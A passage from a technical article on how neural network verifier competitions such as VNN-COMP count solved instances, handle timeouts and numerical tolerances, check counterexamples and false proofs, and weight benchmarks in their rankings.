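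| BaDNB (GPU) | 1,188 | 0 | 1,312 | 100% |

BaDNB's published solved count and mean time mainly reflect which networks it could process, not how fast it searches. It solved the fewest instances of any GPU verifier, but it never timed out, and every instance it failed to solve ended in an error. König and colleagues report a mean time of 1,760 seconds over the 2,308 instances that at least one GPU verifier solved. BaDNB failed on 1,120 of these, and counting each failure as 3,600 seconds adds 1,747 seconds to the mean. On the instances it solved, it took about 25 seconds on average.

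The last column has a different bias. If a verifier fails mostly on large or unusual networks, leaving those out means it is scored on an easier set than the other verifiers. Neurify's 58% and Marabou's 40% come from different instances, so they don't show that Neurify would score higher on the same ones.

Instances that fail for lack of memory may also time out when the verifier has more. With 3 gigabytes, nnenum had 746 memory failures. With 30 gigabytes, it had 667 timeouts instead and solved only 79 more instances.

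The error counts for the GPU verifiers on CIFAR-10 contain a mistake. Errors and solved instances should add up to 2,500 for each verifier, as they do on MNIST, but here they exceed it:

| Verifier | Solved | Undecided (2,500 minus solved) | Undecided by the error counts | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaDNB | 2,332 | 168 | 266 | 98 |
| β-CROWN | 1,828 | 672 | 772 | 100 |
| MN-BaB | 1,639 | 861 | 961 | 100 |

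The solved counts are probably correct, because they fit the mean times. If BaDNB had left 266 instances undecided, it would have solved only 2,234, at least 130 fewer than the 2,364 that the three verifiers solved between them. Those failures alone would bring its mean time to 198 seconds, but the study reports 116. The excess in the error counts is close to 100, the number of images for a single network, so these counts may include one network too many or come from an earlier set of runs. The three verifiers rank in the same order by either count.

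In VNN-COMP, some instances go unsolved by a tool because its team never entered the benchmark. Bright supports only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU, and its team entered 11 of the 24 regular-track benchmarks. Bright solved 2,048 instances in total, while PyRAT solved 2,679. On the 11 benchmarks that Bright's team entered, PyRAT solved 2,131, so most of the gap comes from the other 13. The gap in the totals therefore matters little to someone verifying a small ReLU network, though Bright can't be used on a vision transformer.

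### One example under several rules

Suppose two verifiers run on ten instances with a limit of 100 seconds per instance. Verifier X solves instances 1 to 5 in 10 seconds each and instances 6 to 8 in 60 seconds each. It times out on the last two. Verifier Y solves instances 1 to 5 in 4 seconds each and stops with an error after one second on each of the other five.

| Rule for undecided instances | X | Y | Ahead |
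|---|---|---|---|
| Zero points, one point for each solved instance | 8 | 5 | X |
| Mean time, undecided instances left out | 28.8 s | 4 s | Y |
| Mean time, undecided instances at the full limit | 43 s | 52 s | X |
| Mean time, only instances that both solved | 10 s | 4 s | Y |
| Mean time, each run at its actual length | 43 s | 2.5 s | Y |

The last rule is wrong because it rewards Y for crashing quickly. This mistake is easy to make when a script averages running times without checking the answers.

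The other rules are defensible but measure different things. VNN-COMP gives zero points for a timeout, an error or an "unknown", which suits a user who only wants answers within the time limit. Counting an undecided instance as if it took the full limit, as König and colleagues do, combines speed and coverage in one number, but that number depends on the limit. PAR-2 depends on it even more because it counts twice the limit. Leaving out each verifier's own undecided instances means comparing X on eight instances with Y on five, and X's three extra instances are the slow ones.

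Restricting the mean to instances that every verifier solved makes the comparison of speed fair, because it uses the same instances for each verifier, but few may remain. In König and colleagues' study, only 42 of the 2,500 MNIST instances with ReLU networks, and none of the CIFAR-10 ones, were solved by all five CPU verifiers. One weak verifier can remove most of the data, and the instances left are likely to be easy.

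Excluding undecided instances does little harm when there are few of them and the paper reports how many. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which looks for the parts of a network that produce a given behaviour, uses α,β-CROWN with 45 seconds of branch and bound per query. Its robustness statistics leave out cases where the check of a sampling-based method timed out. In the main results, these made up 1% of cases on MNIST and CIFAR-10, 1.6% on traffic signs and 5% on TaxiNet, a network for taxiing aircraft. Leaving out 1% of cases can shift a robustness rate by at most one percentage point, and leaving out 5% by at most five, so readers can judge whether the missing cases could erase a reported difference.

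Researchers sometimes have to apply a time limit to results they didn't produce. The machine used for *FocusBranch* couldn't run a rival tool on one CIFAR-10 network, so the researchers took the tool's published results and counted every instance that had needed more than 1,800 seconds as a timeout. They gave no mean time because the machines differed. That difference also affects the timeouts, since an instance that took 2,000 seconds on one machine might take 1,500 on another. Recounting this way can only shorten a limit, because nobody knows how long the runs stopped at the original limit would have taken.

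### Separate counts for sat and unsat

Papers should report sat and unsat answers separately, because the number of solved instances determines only the width of the range for robust accuracy. A proof (unsat) raises the lower end of the range, and a counterexample (sat) lowers the upper end. If a verifier solves 80 of 100 images, robust accuracy is between 70% and 90% if it found 70 proofs and 10 counterexamples, but between 10% and 30% if it found 10 proofs and 70 counterexamples.

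The 60 competition instances of Challenging Certified Training show the effect for five tools. The last column gives the lowest and highest share of these instances that could be robust, given each tool's answers. This range doesn't apply to the full test sets, because the benchmark was designed to include many hard instances.

| Tool | Unsat | Sat | Undecided | Possible robust share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
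| α,β-CROWN | 27 | 11 | 22 | 45% to 82% |
| Vibecheck | 22 | 11 | 27 | 37% to 82% |
| NeuralSAT | 16 | 4 | 40 | 27% to 93% |
| PyRAT | 6 | 10 | 44 | 10% to 83% |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 11 | 49 | 0% to 82% |

SuperSimple proved nothing, but it found as many counterexamples as the winner, so it gives the same upper end. NeuralSAT solved four more instances than PyRAT, with ten more proofs and six fewer counterexamples. NeuralSAT is therefore the better choice here for someone who needs guarantees, and PyRAT for someone looking for failures to fix.

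Similar differences appear across the whole regular track. NeuralSAT ranks third by unsat answers (1,639) but seventh by sat answers (998). The tool n2v ranks fourth by sat answers (1,045) but tenth by unsat answers (632).

In König and colleagues' study, counting only proofs (unsat answers) changes the winner among the CPU verifiers on both datasets. On the MNIST networks with ReLU, VeriNet solved 45 more instances than nnenum, but nnenum returned 1,686 unsat answers and VeriNet 1,675. On CIFAR-10, nnenum solved the fewest instances but returned the most unsat answers, 26 compared with 20 each for Neurify and VeriNet. Its leads over VeriNet, 11 and 6 instances, are too small to show that it is generally better at proofs.

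## Who decides whether a verifier's answer is correct?

Every count in a results table depends on the verifiers' answers being correct, but only sat answers are easy to check. A sat answer can come with an input that violates the property, and anyone can run the network on that input, usually in well under a second, to see whether the output is unacceptable. An unsat answer usually comes with no evidence, and running the same verifier again would repeat any mistake in its calculation.

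In practice, people believe an unsat answer until somebody finds a counterexample. This is worrying because a false unsat answer is more dangerous than a false sat answer. It may lead an engineer to deploy a network that fails.

### From majority vote to counterexamples

When some tools answered sat and others unsat in VNN-COMP 2021, the scoring script took the majority's answer as correct and ignored ties, according to the notes in *vnncomp2021 results*. Anyone who reran the script could instead ignore all conflicts, or count an answer as wrong only if a single tool disagreed with all the others.

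Majority voting can mark the only correct verifier as wrong. Suppose three verifiers answer unsat because they share a faulty library, and a fourth finds a real counterexample. The fourth loses the vote, even though running the network on the counterexample would show that it is right. Verifiers often share libraries. For example, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and SuperSimple all calculate bounds with the auto_LiRPA package.

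In 2022 the organisers introduced a standard format for counterexamples, and tools now have to supply one with each sat answer. Kaulen and colleagues give the resulting rule in the report on the 2025 competition. When tools disagree, the burden of proof is on the tool that answers sat, and its answer is correct exactly if its counterexample is valid. The organisers run the network on the submitted input with ONNX Runtime, a widely used program for running networks. They ignore the output that the tool reported, because some tools left it out or gave values that differed from ONNX Runtime's. (Troxell and colleagues still describe VNN-COMP as settling such disagreements by majority vote, which is out of date.)

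One valid counterexample now overrides any number of unsat answers. If no competitor finds a counterexample, an unsat answer gets full credit whether or not the tool proved anything. A wrong answer loses fifteen times as many points as a correct one earns, but a false unsat answer is penalized only once someone finds a counterexample.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from the 2023 competition. Marabou reported every instance of the vision transformer benchmark as proved, and no participant found a counterexample. Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver it used. This is another reason to doubt ACT's perfect result on the same benchmark in 2026.

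A tool can also lose points for a badly written counterexample. Ladner and colleagues (2026) list 955 incorrect results for Agate, ten times as many as for the next tool. Agate's developer, David Shriver, reports that a last-minute bug produced invalid counterexamples. The published totals combine incorrect answers with missing counterexamples, so they don't show how many false proofs each tool gave.

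### Why a counterexample can fail on another machine

Networks usually run in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, which keeps about seven significant digits and rounds after each operation, so the order of additions can change the result. For example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 equals 0 because rounding removes the 1, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 equals 1. A network adds up thousands of products, and a GPU and a CPU may add them in different orders, so the same input can give slightly different outputs.

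Suppose a property fails when a wrong label's score minus the correct label's score is zero or more. If the difference is 0.3, the input will be a counterexample on every machine. If the difference is 0.0000002 on the GPU that ran the verifier but −0.0000001 on the CPU that checks the answer, the input is a counterexample only on the GPU. Attacks can produce such borderline inputs because they can stop as soon as the difference reaches zero.

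One remedy is a tolerance, which accepts a counterexample that misses the condition by a tiny amount, but this can change the correct answer. For example, if a network returns its input unchanged and inputs range from 0 to 1, the output can't reach 1.00005, so the answer to whether it can is unsat. With a tolerance of 0.0001 on the output, $x = 1$ counts as a counterexample and the answer becomes sat. A verifier that proved the original property and a tool that returned $x = 1$ would contradict each other, even though each answer is correct under one of the two conditions.

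A tolerance on the input is even riskier, because the network can magnify it. If the output changes 1,000 times as fast as the input, an input 0.000001 outside its limit can move the output by 0.001.

### The two rankings of 2025

Four months after the 2025 competition, Wu (2025) told the participants in *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* that some counterexamples were valid on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore published two rankings. The official ranking requires the input to violate the property with no tolerance when the organisers replay it. The other accepts violations within a tolerance of 0.000001.

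| Tool | Score, zero tolerance | Score, with tolerance | Credited unsat, zero tolerance | Credited unsat, with tolerance | Wrong, zero tolerance | Wrong, with tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 1,493 | 1,493 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 1,382 | 1,370 | 5 | 17 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 1,074 | 1,072 | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 926 | 908 | 2 | 20 |
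| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 747 | 728 | 0 | 19 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 810 | 810 | 0 | 0 |
| SobolBox | 593.3 | 529.0 | 1,122 | 740 | 55 | 437 |

The two rankings differ only in fifth and sixth place. NNV drops behind nnenum because 19 of its unsat answers now count as wrong. The results for nnenum don't change, and its score rises slightly only because scores are relative to the best tool on each benchmark.

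For every tool, the increase in wrong answers equals the drop in credited unsat answers, and the number of credited sat answers doesn't change. The borderline counterexamples apparently received credit under zero tolerance too, so the tolerance changed only whether they could refute another tool's unsat answer.

SobolBox accounts for most of the change. It runs the network on sample inputs from across the region, uses local optimisation to push the most extreme outputs further, and answers unsat if the range of outputs it has found contains no violation. This isn't a proof in the usual sense. An input it never tried could still give an output outside that range, so its developer, Sarthak Das, calls the unsat answers "high-confidence but unsound". The zero-tolerance ranking still credits 1,122 of them, more than PyRAT earned with calculated bounds.

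With the tolerance, 382 of those 1,122 answers count as wrong, about a third. Some of them may be correct, because the tolerance can make a true property look false. But none of nnenum's 810 unsat answers count as wrong, which suggests the tolerance didn't often do this. This evidence is weak, since nnenum may have timed out or answered sat on the borderline instances.

Nobody refuted the remaining 740 answers, but that doesn't prove them correct. SobolBox still received credit for 204 unsat answers in 2026. NNV and its successor n2v can also give unsat answers that fall short of a proof, because each includes a method for larger networks that gives only probabilistic guarantees. The competition totals don't show how many of their unsat answers came from that method. Organisers could fix this by asking each tool to label such answers and counting them separately.

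### The fixed reference environment of 2026

For 2026, the organisers stopped allowing any tolerance on the input, so a counterexample must lie exactly within the original limits. To check one, they run the network on it with ONNX Runtime 1.26.0 under Python 3.12, on a CPU, and compare the result with the output condition.

| Input within the limits | Output violates the property | Treatment of the sat answer | Can refute an unsat answer |
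|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Exactly | Correct | Yes |
| Yes | Only within 0.0001 | Correct within tolerance | No |
| Yes | Not even within 0.0001 | Incorrect | No |
| No | Any output | Incorrect | No |

The output tolerance is a hundred times as large as in 2025, but a borderline counterexample now protects the tool that found it from a penalty without affecting other tools' answers. Under this rule, the tolerance could not have turned SobolBox's 382 answers from credited to wrong.

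Ladner and colleagues are less clear about how many points a borderline counterexample earns. They first write that only exact counterexamples received the regular score for a correct sat answer, but then that those within tolerance "received full points", which they explain as not being penalised. The first statement suggests that borderline counterexamples earn no points, while the second suggests they earn as many as exact ones. Full points seem more likely, because the credited sat answers in 2025 didn't depend on the tolerance. Checking the published scoring scripts would settle the question.

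If borderline counterexamples earn full points, two contradictory answers can still both get credit on the same instance. Ladner and colleagues criticise the earlier rules for allowing this, but the new rule limits it to cases where an allowed input produces an output within 0.0001 of a violation.

Using the same version of ONNX Runtime for every check makes the checks repeatable, but ONNX Runtime also rounds, so its output isn't the exact mathematical value either. Another version could reverse a borderline verdict. The processor can also vary, because each check runs on the type of machine that the team chose, and three of the 13 tools used a different type from the other ten. In principle, two tools could submit the same input and get different verdicts.

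Developers can avoid most of these disputes by having their tools replay each counterexample on a CPU before reporting it, and continue searching if the violation is tiny. Kaulen and colleagues suggest research on counterexamples that remain valid across different hardware.

### Benchmarks with known answers

Comparing tools with each other can't expose a false proof if none of them finds a counterexample, so researchers have built benchmarks whose answers they know in advance.

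#### SoundnessBench

Zhou and colleagues train 26 small networks to have hidden counterexamples. For each network, they generate random inputs with random labels and choose ten points where the network should give a wrong label, each near the edge of the allowed region around one of these inputs. They then train the network to give the wrong label at these points and resist attacks everywhere else, two aims that conflict. The wrong label's score should lead by only about 0.01, because a larger lead makes the point easier for an attack to find. Each training round reuses the attacks from the previous 300 rounds so that the network stays resistant to them.

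After training, the researchers search for the planted points with 1,000 restarts of a 5,000-step PGD attack and with AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. They keep only the instances on which every attack fails, which leaves 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. They also add ten ordinary instances per network so that developers can't assume the answer is always sat.

They tested four verifiers, with two ways of splitting the problem for α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT and two versions of Marabou. These are the numbers of false unsat answers, calculated from the percentages they report:

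| Verifier | False unsat answers | Networks affected |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| α,β-CROWN, splitting on inputs | 7 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on neurons | 10 | Average pooling |
| NeuralSAT, splitting on inputs | 4 | Average pooling |
| Marabou, 2023 version | 29 | Tanh and vision transformers |
| Marabou, 2024 version | 0 | None |
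| PyRAT | 0 | None |

The errors of α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both came from a bug in auto_LiRPA, the package they use to compute bounds. An average-pooling layer replaces each small window of values with its mean. auto_LiRPA was written as if the window always moves by its own width, and it gave wrong bounds without warning for networks where it doesn't. Until the package's developers fixed the bug, agreement between the two tools on such a network was hardly independent confirmation, and a majority vote could have counted the same error twice. Marabou's developers suspect that its errors come from a problem in its interaction with the commercial optimiser Gurobi, but they don't know the exact cause.

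Giving no false answers on SoundnessBench is only weak evidence that a verifier is sound, because a verifier that times out on every instance also gives none. PyRAT proved 25% of the ordinary instances on the simplest convolutional networks, compared with 45% for α,β-CROWN when it splits on neurons, so PyRAT had fewer chances to make a mistake. PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou also don't support the vision transformers, on which the 2023 version of Marabou gave 19 of its 29 false answers.

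VNN-COMP includes a smaller version of SoundnessBench. In 2025, its public description stated that every instance was sat, which revealed the answers that the ordinary instances were meant to hide. A developer could have stopped a tool from answering unsat on this benchmark. The 2026 description says only that some instances contain planted counterexamples.

#### SAT ReLU

The correct answers in Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark in VNN-COMP come from 100 random logic formulas with 2 to 100 variables. Each variable can be true (1) or false (0). A formula consists of clauses such as "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_3$ is true", and a solution must satisfy every clause. Half of the formulas have a solution.

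Manino turns each formula into a network with one hidden layer. For the clause above, a suitable neuron is

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1 - x_3),$$

where ReLU replaces negative values with zero. With inputs of 0 or 1, it equals 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds. Subtracting all such neurons from 1 gives an output $y_1$ that reaches 1 only if every clause holds. A verifier also considers inputs between 0 and 1, so a second output has to rule them out:

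$$y_2 = \sum_i \bigl(\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - 1)\bigr).$$

Each term is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between. A counterexample with $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$ therefore exists exactly when the formula has a solution. This layout needs one hidden neuron per clause and two per variable, which matches the size of the benchmark's networks.

SAT ReLU can expose errors in both directions, but only in the parts of a verifier that it uses. Its networks have no pooling layers, so it could not have revealed the auto_LiRPA bug.

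#### VeriStress-GT

VeriStress-GT, the instance generator by Troxell and colleagues, builds networks that are robust by construction. One of its nine methods uses pairs of neurons that receive the same signal $s$ with different constants added, such as

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s + 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(s).$$

This difference is never negative. The correct label's score is a positive constant plus the average of many such differences, and all other scores are zero, so the correct label always has the highest score. A verifier that bounds the two neurons separately ignores the fact that both depend on $s$. If $s$ lies between −1 and 1, the first neuron can be as low as 0 and the second as high as 1, so the verifier computes a lower bound of −1 for the difference and raises a false alarm.

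Five verifiers ran on 225 instances, all robust, with a limit of 600 seconds. The table totals their results by network type.

| Verifier | Attention and polynomial networks (57) | Other networks (168) | Total (225) |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 51 | 142 | 193 |
| NeuralSAT | 46 | 142 | 188 |
| PyRAT | 17 | 143 | 160 |
| Marabou | 0 | 122 | 122 |
| nnenum | 0 | 105 | 105 |

On the 168 other networks, the top three are within one instance of each other. α,β-CROWN's overall lead over PyRAT comes entirely from attention and polynomial networks, many of which PyRAT couldn't process.

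Because the correct answer is always unsat, these instances can reveal false counterexamples, such as those caused by numerical tolerances near the critical radius, but not false proofs. Troxell and colleagues therefore also generated instances with a radius slightly above the critical one. One popular verifier wrongly answered unsat on some of them because it mishandled output conditions joined by "or", a bug its developers have fixed. Robustness properties in VNN-COMP use such conditions because a counterexample may produce any wrong label.

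The competition doesn't yet seem to score verifiers against known answers, since its 2025 and 2026 reports both list doing so as an idea for the future. If so, a false unsat answer on SAT ReLU or SoundnessBench would still earn credit unless a competitor found a counterexample, and SoundnessBench's counterexamples are designed to be hard to find. Scoring these two benchmarks against their known answers would be an easy improvement.

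### Proofs for unsat answers

A verifier could also support its unsat answers with a proof that a separate program checks. For branch and bound, the proof would list the cases into which the verifier split the problem and give a reason why each case contains no counterexample. The checker would confirm that the cases together cover every allowed input, and then check each reason.

In a ReLU network, once a case fixes whether each neuron's input is positive or negative, the conditions for a counterexample become linear inequalities, $Ax \le b$. A standard result called Farkas' lemma states that these have no solution exactly when there are multipliers $y \ge 0$ with

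$$y^{\top}A = 0 \quad \text{and} \quad y^{\top}b < 0 .$$

For example, suppose a counterexample would need $x \le 1$ and $-x \le -2$ (that is, $x \ge 2$). Adding the two inequalities gives $0 \le -1$, which is impossible, so the multipliers 1 and 1 prove that no such counterexample exists. Finding the multipliers can take a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition. The checker can use exact fractions, so rounding can't affect the result.

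The main drawback is the size of the proof, because each case needs its own multipliers. A search that ends with 100,000 cases of 10,000 inequalities each could need a billion multipliers, or 8 gigabytes at eight bytes each. Many would be zero, and a verifier that can close a case without fixing every neuron needs fewer cases. The checker still has to go through every case, and calculating with exact fractions is much slower than ordinary computer arithmetic. Proofs are also harder to produce for the fastest verifiers, because their bounds come from rounded GPU calculations. A bound that is barely positive after rounding may not be positive in exact arithmetic, and the verifier would then have to split that case further.

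Developers also have to add proof production to each verifier and any outside solver it calls. Zhou and colleagues note that existing proof-producing verifiers are tied to one underlying program, so they can't check other programs' answers. Solvers for logical formulas have produced checkable proofs for years. In neural network verification, Ladner and colleagues call mandatory unsat proofs a longer-term goal, and they cite three papers on producing them, one by the developers of NeuralSAT.

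Some verifier bugs can be found without a full proof. ACT runs the network on sample inputs and checks that the results fall within the bounds it calculated. If a result falls outside them, the bounds are wrong. This check takes little computation, but it can miss errors that affect only a small part of the input region.

Even a checked proof usually applies to the network as an exact mathematical formula, while the installed network rounds its calculations. If the correct label's score leads by only 0.0000001 at some input, rounding could reverse the result. PyRAT's developers say that its analysis accounts for rounding when it runs on a CPU. With other verifiers, a user can ask for proof of a stronger property, such as a lead of at least 0.001 for the correct label. This protects against rounding errors if rounding on the target machine can't change the lead by that much.

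## How do the scoring rules of VNN-COMP shape its ranking?

VNN-COMP ranks tools by total points, so a tool can rank above another that solved more instances. In the official 2025 ranking, NNV came fifth with 1,101 solved instances and nnenum came sixth with 1,596. Such reversals happen because the competition gives every benchmark the same weight and deducts points for wrong answers.

### The current rule

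A tool gets 10 points for each correct answer, whether sat or unsat, and loses 150 for each incorrect one. Undecided instances earn nothing. The organisers add up the points on each benchmark and scale them so that the best tool gets 100, then sum these scores over all benchmarks. If tool $t$ gives $r$ correct and $w$ incorrect answers on benchmark $b$, then

$$P_{t,b} = 10\,r - 150\,w, \qquad S_t = \sum_b 100\cdot\frac{\max(0,\,P_{t,b})}{\max_u P_{u,b}},$$

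where $u$ runs over all tools. The written rules don't mention the cut-off at zero, but the results that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026 show it. On safeNLP, Agate had −97,530 points and received a score of 0.

On SoundnessBench in 2026, for example, α,β-CROWN gave 59 correct answers and one incorrect one, for 440 points, while Vibecheck gave 53 correct answers and no incorrect ones, for 530. Vibecheck therefore received a benchmark score of 100 and α,β-CROWN 83.0. If α,β-CROWN had left the instance it got wrong undecided, it would have scored 100 and Vibecheck 89.8. That one answer changed the difference between the top two tools' scores by 27 points, and α,β-CROWN's final lead was only 65.4 (2,344.0 to 2,278.6).

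### What one answer is worth

Because of the scaling, the value of an answer depends on the benchmark. The table shows this for seven of the 24 benchmarks in the 2026 regular track. The last column ignores the cut-off at zero.

| Benchmark | Instances | Points of the best tool | Value of a correct answer | Cost of an incorrect answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cersyve | 12 | 120 | 8.3 | 125 |
| VGGNet16 | 18 | 180 | 5.6 | 83 |
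| Traffic signs | 45 | 360 | 2.8 | 42 |
| Challenging Certified Training | 60 | 380 | 2.6 | 39 |
| ACAS Xu | 186 | 1,860 | 0.54 | 8.1 |
| ViT | 200 | 2,000 | 0.50 | 7.5 |
| safeNLP | 1,080 | 10,800 | 0.09 | 1.4 |

One answer on cersyve, a benchmark about safety certificates for control systems, counts as much as 90 answers on safeNLP. This unequal weighting also appears in the contest for first place, where Vibecheck lost 38.9 points by solving 14 fewer instances than α,β-CROWN on traffic signs, but only 6.0 points by solving 12 fewer on ViT.

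The value of an instance also depends on how well the best tool does. Each instance of a benchmark is worth a lot if no tool solves more than a few, and one tool with an unusually high count lowers every other tool's score. In the official 2025 results, NNV reported 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances as unsat and scored 100, so α,β-CROWN got 67.9 for its 129 correct answers. In the alternative ranking, where slightly weaker counterexamples could refute a proof, NNV dropped to zero on this benchmark and α,β-CROWN rose to 100 with the same answers.

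### When a wrong answer pays

A wrong answer cancels fifteen correct ones, so a tool's score on a benchmark falls to zero once one in sixteen of its answers (6.25%) is wrong. On safeNLP in 2026, nnenum gave 841 correct answers and 54 wrong ones, an error rate of 6.0%, and scored 2.9 points. NeuralSAT gave 963 correct answers and 86 wrong ones, an error rate of 8.2%, and scored zero. Without the wrong answers, nnenum would have scored 77.9 and NeuralSAT 89.2.

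On a small benchmark, one wrong answer can cancel all the points a tool earns from correct ones. In 2025 CORA solved 11 of the 12 cersyve instances and got the other one wrong. This left it with −40 points, so its score for the benchmark was zero, the same as for a tool that never entered.

If the organisers catch every mistake, giving an uncertain answer raises a tool's expected score when the chance of being right is above 15/16, or 93.75%. But they catch a false unsat answer only if some tool finds a counterexample, so guessing unsat can raise the expected score even when the chance of being right is much lower. SobolBox, whose unsat answers aren't proofs, scored 64.4 on safeNLP in the official 2025 ranking because only 21 of its 1,031 answers there counted as wrong.

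In an extreme case, a program that answered unsat to everything, without analysing the network or proving anything, would have scored about 473 points in 2026. That would have beaten SobolBox and Agate and come close to nnenum's 489.3. The program would have scored 100 each on ViT, VGGNet16, nn4sys (which covers networks used in databases and video streaming) and the object-detection benchmark YOLO, because no tool found a counterexample on any of them. It would have gained another 73 on LinearizeNN, where only one of the 60 instances has a known counterexample. The organisers would surely reject such an entry.

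The cut-off at zero makes guessing even safer, because a tool's losses on one benchmark can't carry over to others. A tool that expects to score little on a benchmark therefore risks only those few points. Without the cut-off, NeuralSAT would have lost another 30 points for its errors on safeNLP, and Agate would have lost 903 on that benchmark alone. There is also a good reason for the cut-off: without it, one bug on one benchmark could cancel all the points a tool earned on the rest.

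The rules also penalize false proofs and invalid counterexamples equally. That seems too simple, because false proofs are more dangerous and harder to detect. Agate gave 254 correct unsat answers but finished with no points, because on every benchmark where it gave them, it also produced enough invalid counterexamples to bring its score there to zero.

### How the rule has changed since 2021

The 2021 rules gave a sat answer 1 point instead of 10 if random testing had already found a counterexample, so tools could not earn full points on instances that needed no real search. The current rules give 10 points for every valid counterexample. SuperSimple, which searches for counterexamples using only a standard attack, found 1,007 on the regular track in 2026, compared with 1,182 for α,β-CROWN. Many of SuperSimple's would probably have earned full points under the 2021 rules too, because a standard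 attack finds counterexamples that random testing misses.

The penalty for a wrong answer was 100 points until 2022 and has been 150 since. Under the old penalty, a tool's score fell to zero when one in eleven of its answers was wrong. With that penalty, NeuralSAT would have kept 9.5 points on safeNLP in 2026 and nnenum 27.9, but neither tool's rank would have changed.

The fastest tool on an instance also used to get 2 extra points, and the second fastest got 1. In an ACAS Xu example from VNN-COMP's 2021 scoring notes, nnenum took 6.4 seconds on one property and got 12 points, while Venus2 took 10.5 seconds and got 11. VeriNet, OVAL and α,β-CROWN took 41.1, 62.5 and 64.8 seconds, and each got 10.

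The speed bonus could place a tool above one that solved more instances. Suppose only two tools enter a benchmark with 100 instances. Tool A solves 93 and is faster on all of them, so it gets 93 × 12 = 1,116 points. Tool B solves all 100 but gets 1,107 points, with 11 for each of the 93 instances on which it comes second and 12 for each of the other seven.

The 2024 competition was the first without the bonus. Dropping it made the ranking less sensitive to small timing errors, which had affected the 2021 results. Kaulen and colleagues still describe the bonus's absence in 2025 as a change from previous years, probably because they reused the wording of the earlier report.

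α,β-CROWN won in 2021 and VeriNet came second, but third place went to either ERAN or OVAL depending on how the organisers measured start-up time and settled conflicting answers. They subtracted each tool's start-up time from its running times, using one value per tool. ERAN started faster on benchmarks that didn't need the GPU, so this value was too small for its GPU runs. Its times there came out a few seconds too long, and it lost bonus points. After presenting the results, the organisers added an option to measure ERAN's start-up time separately for two groups of benchmarks. The other choice was whether to settle conflicts by majority vote, a method the competition has since abandoned.

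They also removed the results of another tool, RPM, on a set of MNIST networks after finding that it had misread the property files. The results affected by Agate's last-minute bug in 2026 still counted. Either policy is defensible, but the choice between them can affect the ranking as much as the size of the penalty does.

### Ranking by solved count instead

The simplest alternative is to rank tools by how many instances they solved, with no scaling and no penalties. For 2026, this gives the following order:

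| Tool | Official points | Official place | Solved | Place by solved count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 2 | 3,108 | 2 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 3 | 2,679 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 4 | 2,637 | 4 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 5 | 1,991 | 6 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 6 | 1,776 | 7 |
| Bright | 1,000.5 | 7 | 2,048 | 5 |
| n2v | 984.5 | 8 | 1,677 | 8 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 9 | 1,551 | 10 |
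| ACT | 650.3 | 10 | 1,558 | 9 |
| nnenum | 489.3 | 11 | 1,378 | 11 |
| SobolBox | 450.8 | 12 | 559 | 12 |
| Agate | 0 | 13 | 254 | 13 |

Eight of the 13 tools keep their places, including the top four. Bright moves up two places, past NNV and CORA, and ACT and SuperSimple swap places.

ACT and SuperSimple scored so closely that penalties for wrong answers determined their order. ACT gave seven wrong answers on a benchmark about shifted MNIST digits and scored zero there, although it had solved 65 of the 72 instances. SuperSimple lost 65 points on SAT ReLU, also because of wrong answers. Without these penalties, ACT would have finished about 37 points ahead.

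PyRAT ranks ahead of NeuralSAT under both rules, but only because the penalties offset what NeuralSAT gains from the scaling. NeuralSAT is strong on several small benchmarks, so the scaling tends to place it higher than its solved count suggests. With the scaling but no penalties, it would be third with about 1,860 points to PyRAT's 1,810. With penalties, it would come third only if each were about 20 points or less.

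Ranking by solved counts instead of points would also leave the first four places of the official 2025 ranking unchanged. Below them, nnenum would rise from sixth to fifth and SobolBox from seventh to sixth, while NNV would drop from fifth to last. In the alternative 2025 ranking, which applies a tolerance for counterexamples, points and solved counts give the same order for all seven tools.

### Why NNV beat nnenum

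NNV seems to have placed fifth in 2025 because it scored on many benchmarks, 15 compared with nnenum's 11. On the 11 they shared, nnenum led by 740 points to 596. Most of nnenum's lead in solved instances came from safeNLP, where it solved 976 and NNV solved 348, but those 628 extra instances earned it only 58 more points.

NNV's four other benchmarks added 200.6 points, and half of those came from its 190 unsat answers on CIFAR-100. Without that benchmark, nnenum would have beaten NNV by 740.3 to 696.4. These 190 answers are some of the most doubtful in the competition. α,β-CROWN could prove only 100 instances and found counterexamples on 29. NNV took about 75 to 80 seconds per answer, while the other tools' times ranged from about 10 seconds to the full limit. Such uniform times suggest that NNV used its probabilistic method. NNV's place therefore depended at least as much on the lack of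 a strong counterexample as on the number of benchmarks it could handle.

Bright is a better example of how the rule rewards entering more benchmarks. On the 11 benchmarks that its team entered in 2026, Bright scored 1,000.5 points and PyRAT scored 995.4, even though PyRAT solved 83 more instances. Across the whole track, PyRAT came third and Bright seventh, because PyRAT earned another 818 points on the 13 benchmarks that Bright's team didn't enter.

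### Who chooses the benchmarks that count

When every benchmark is worth up to 100 points, the choice of benchmarks greatly affects the ranking. A benchmark joins the regular track if at least half of the participants vote for it, and otherwise it goes to an extended track with its own ranking.

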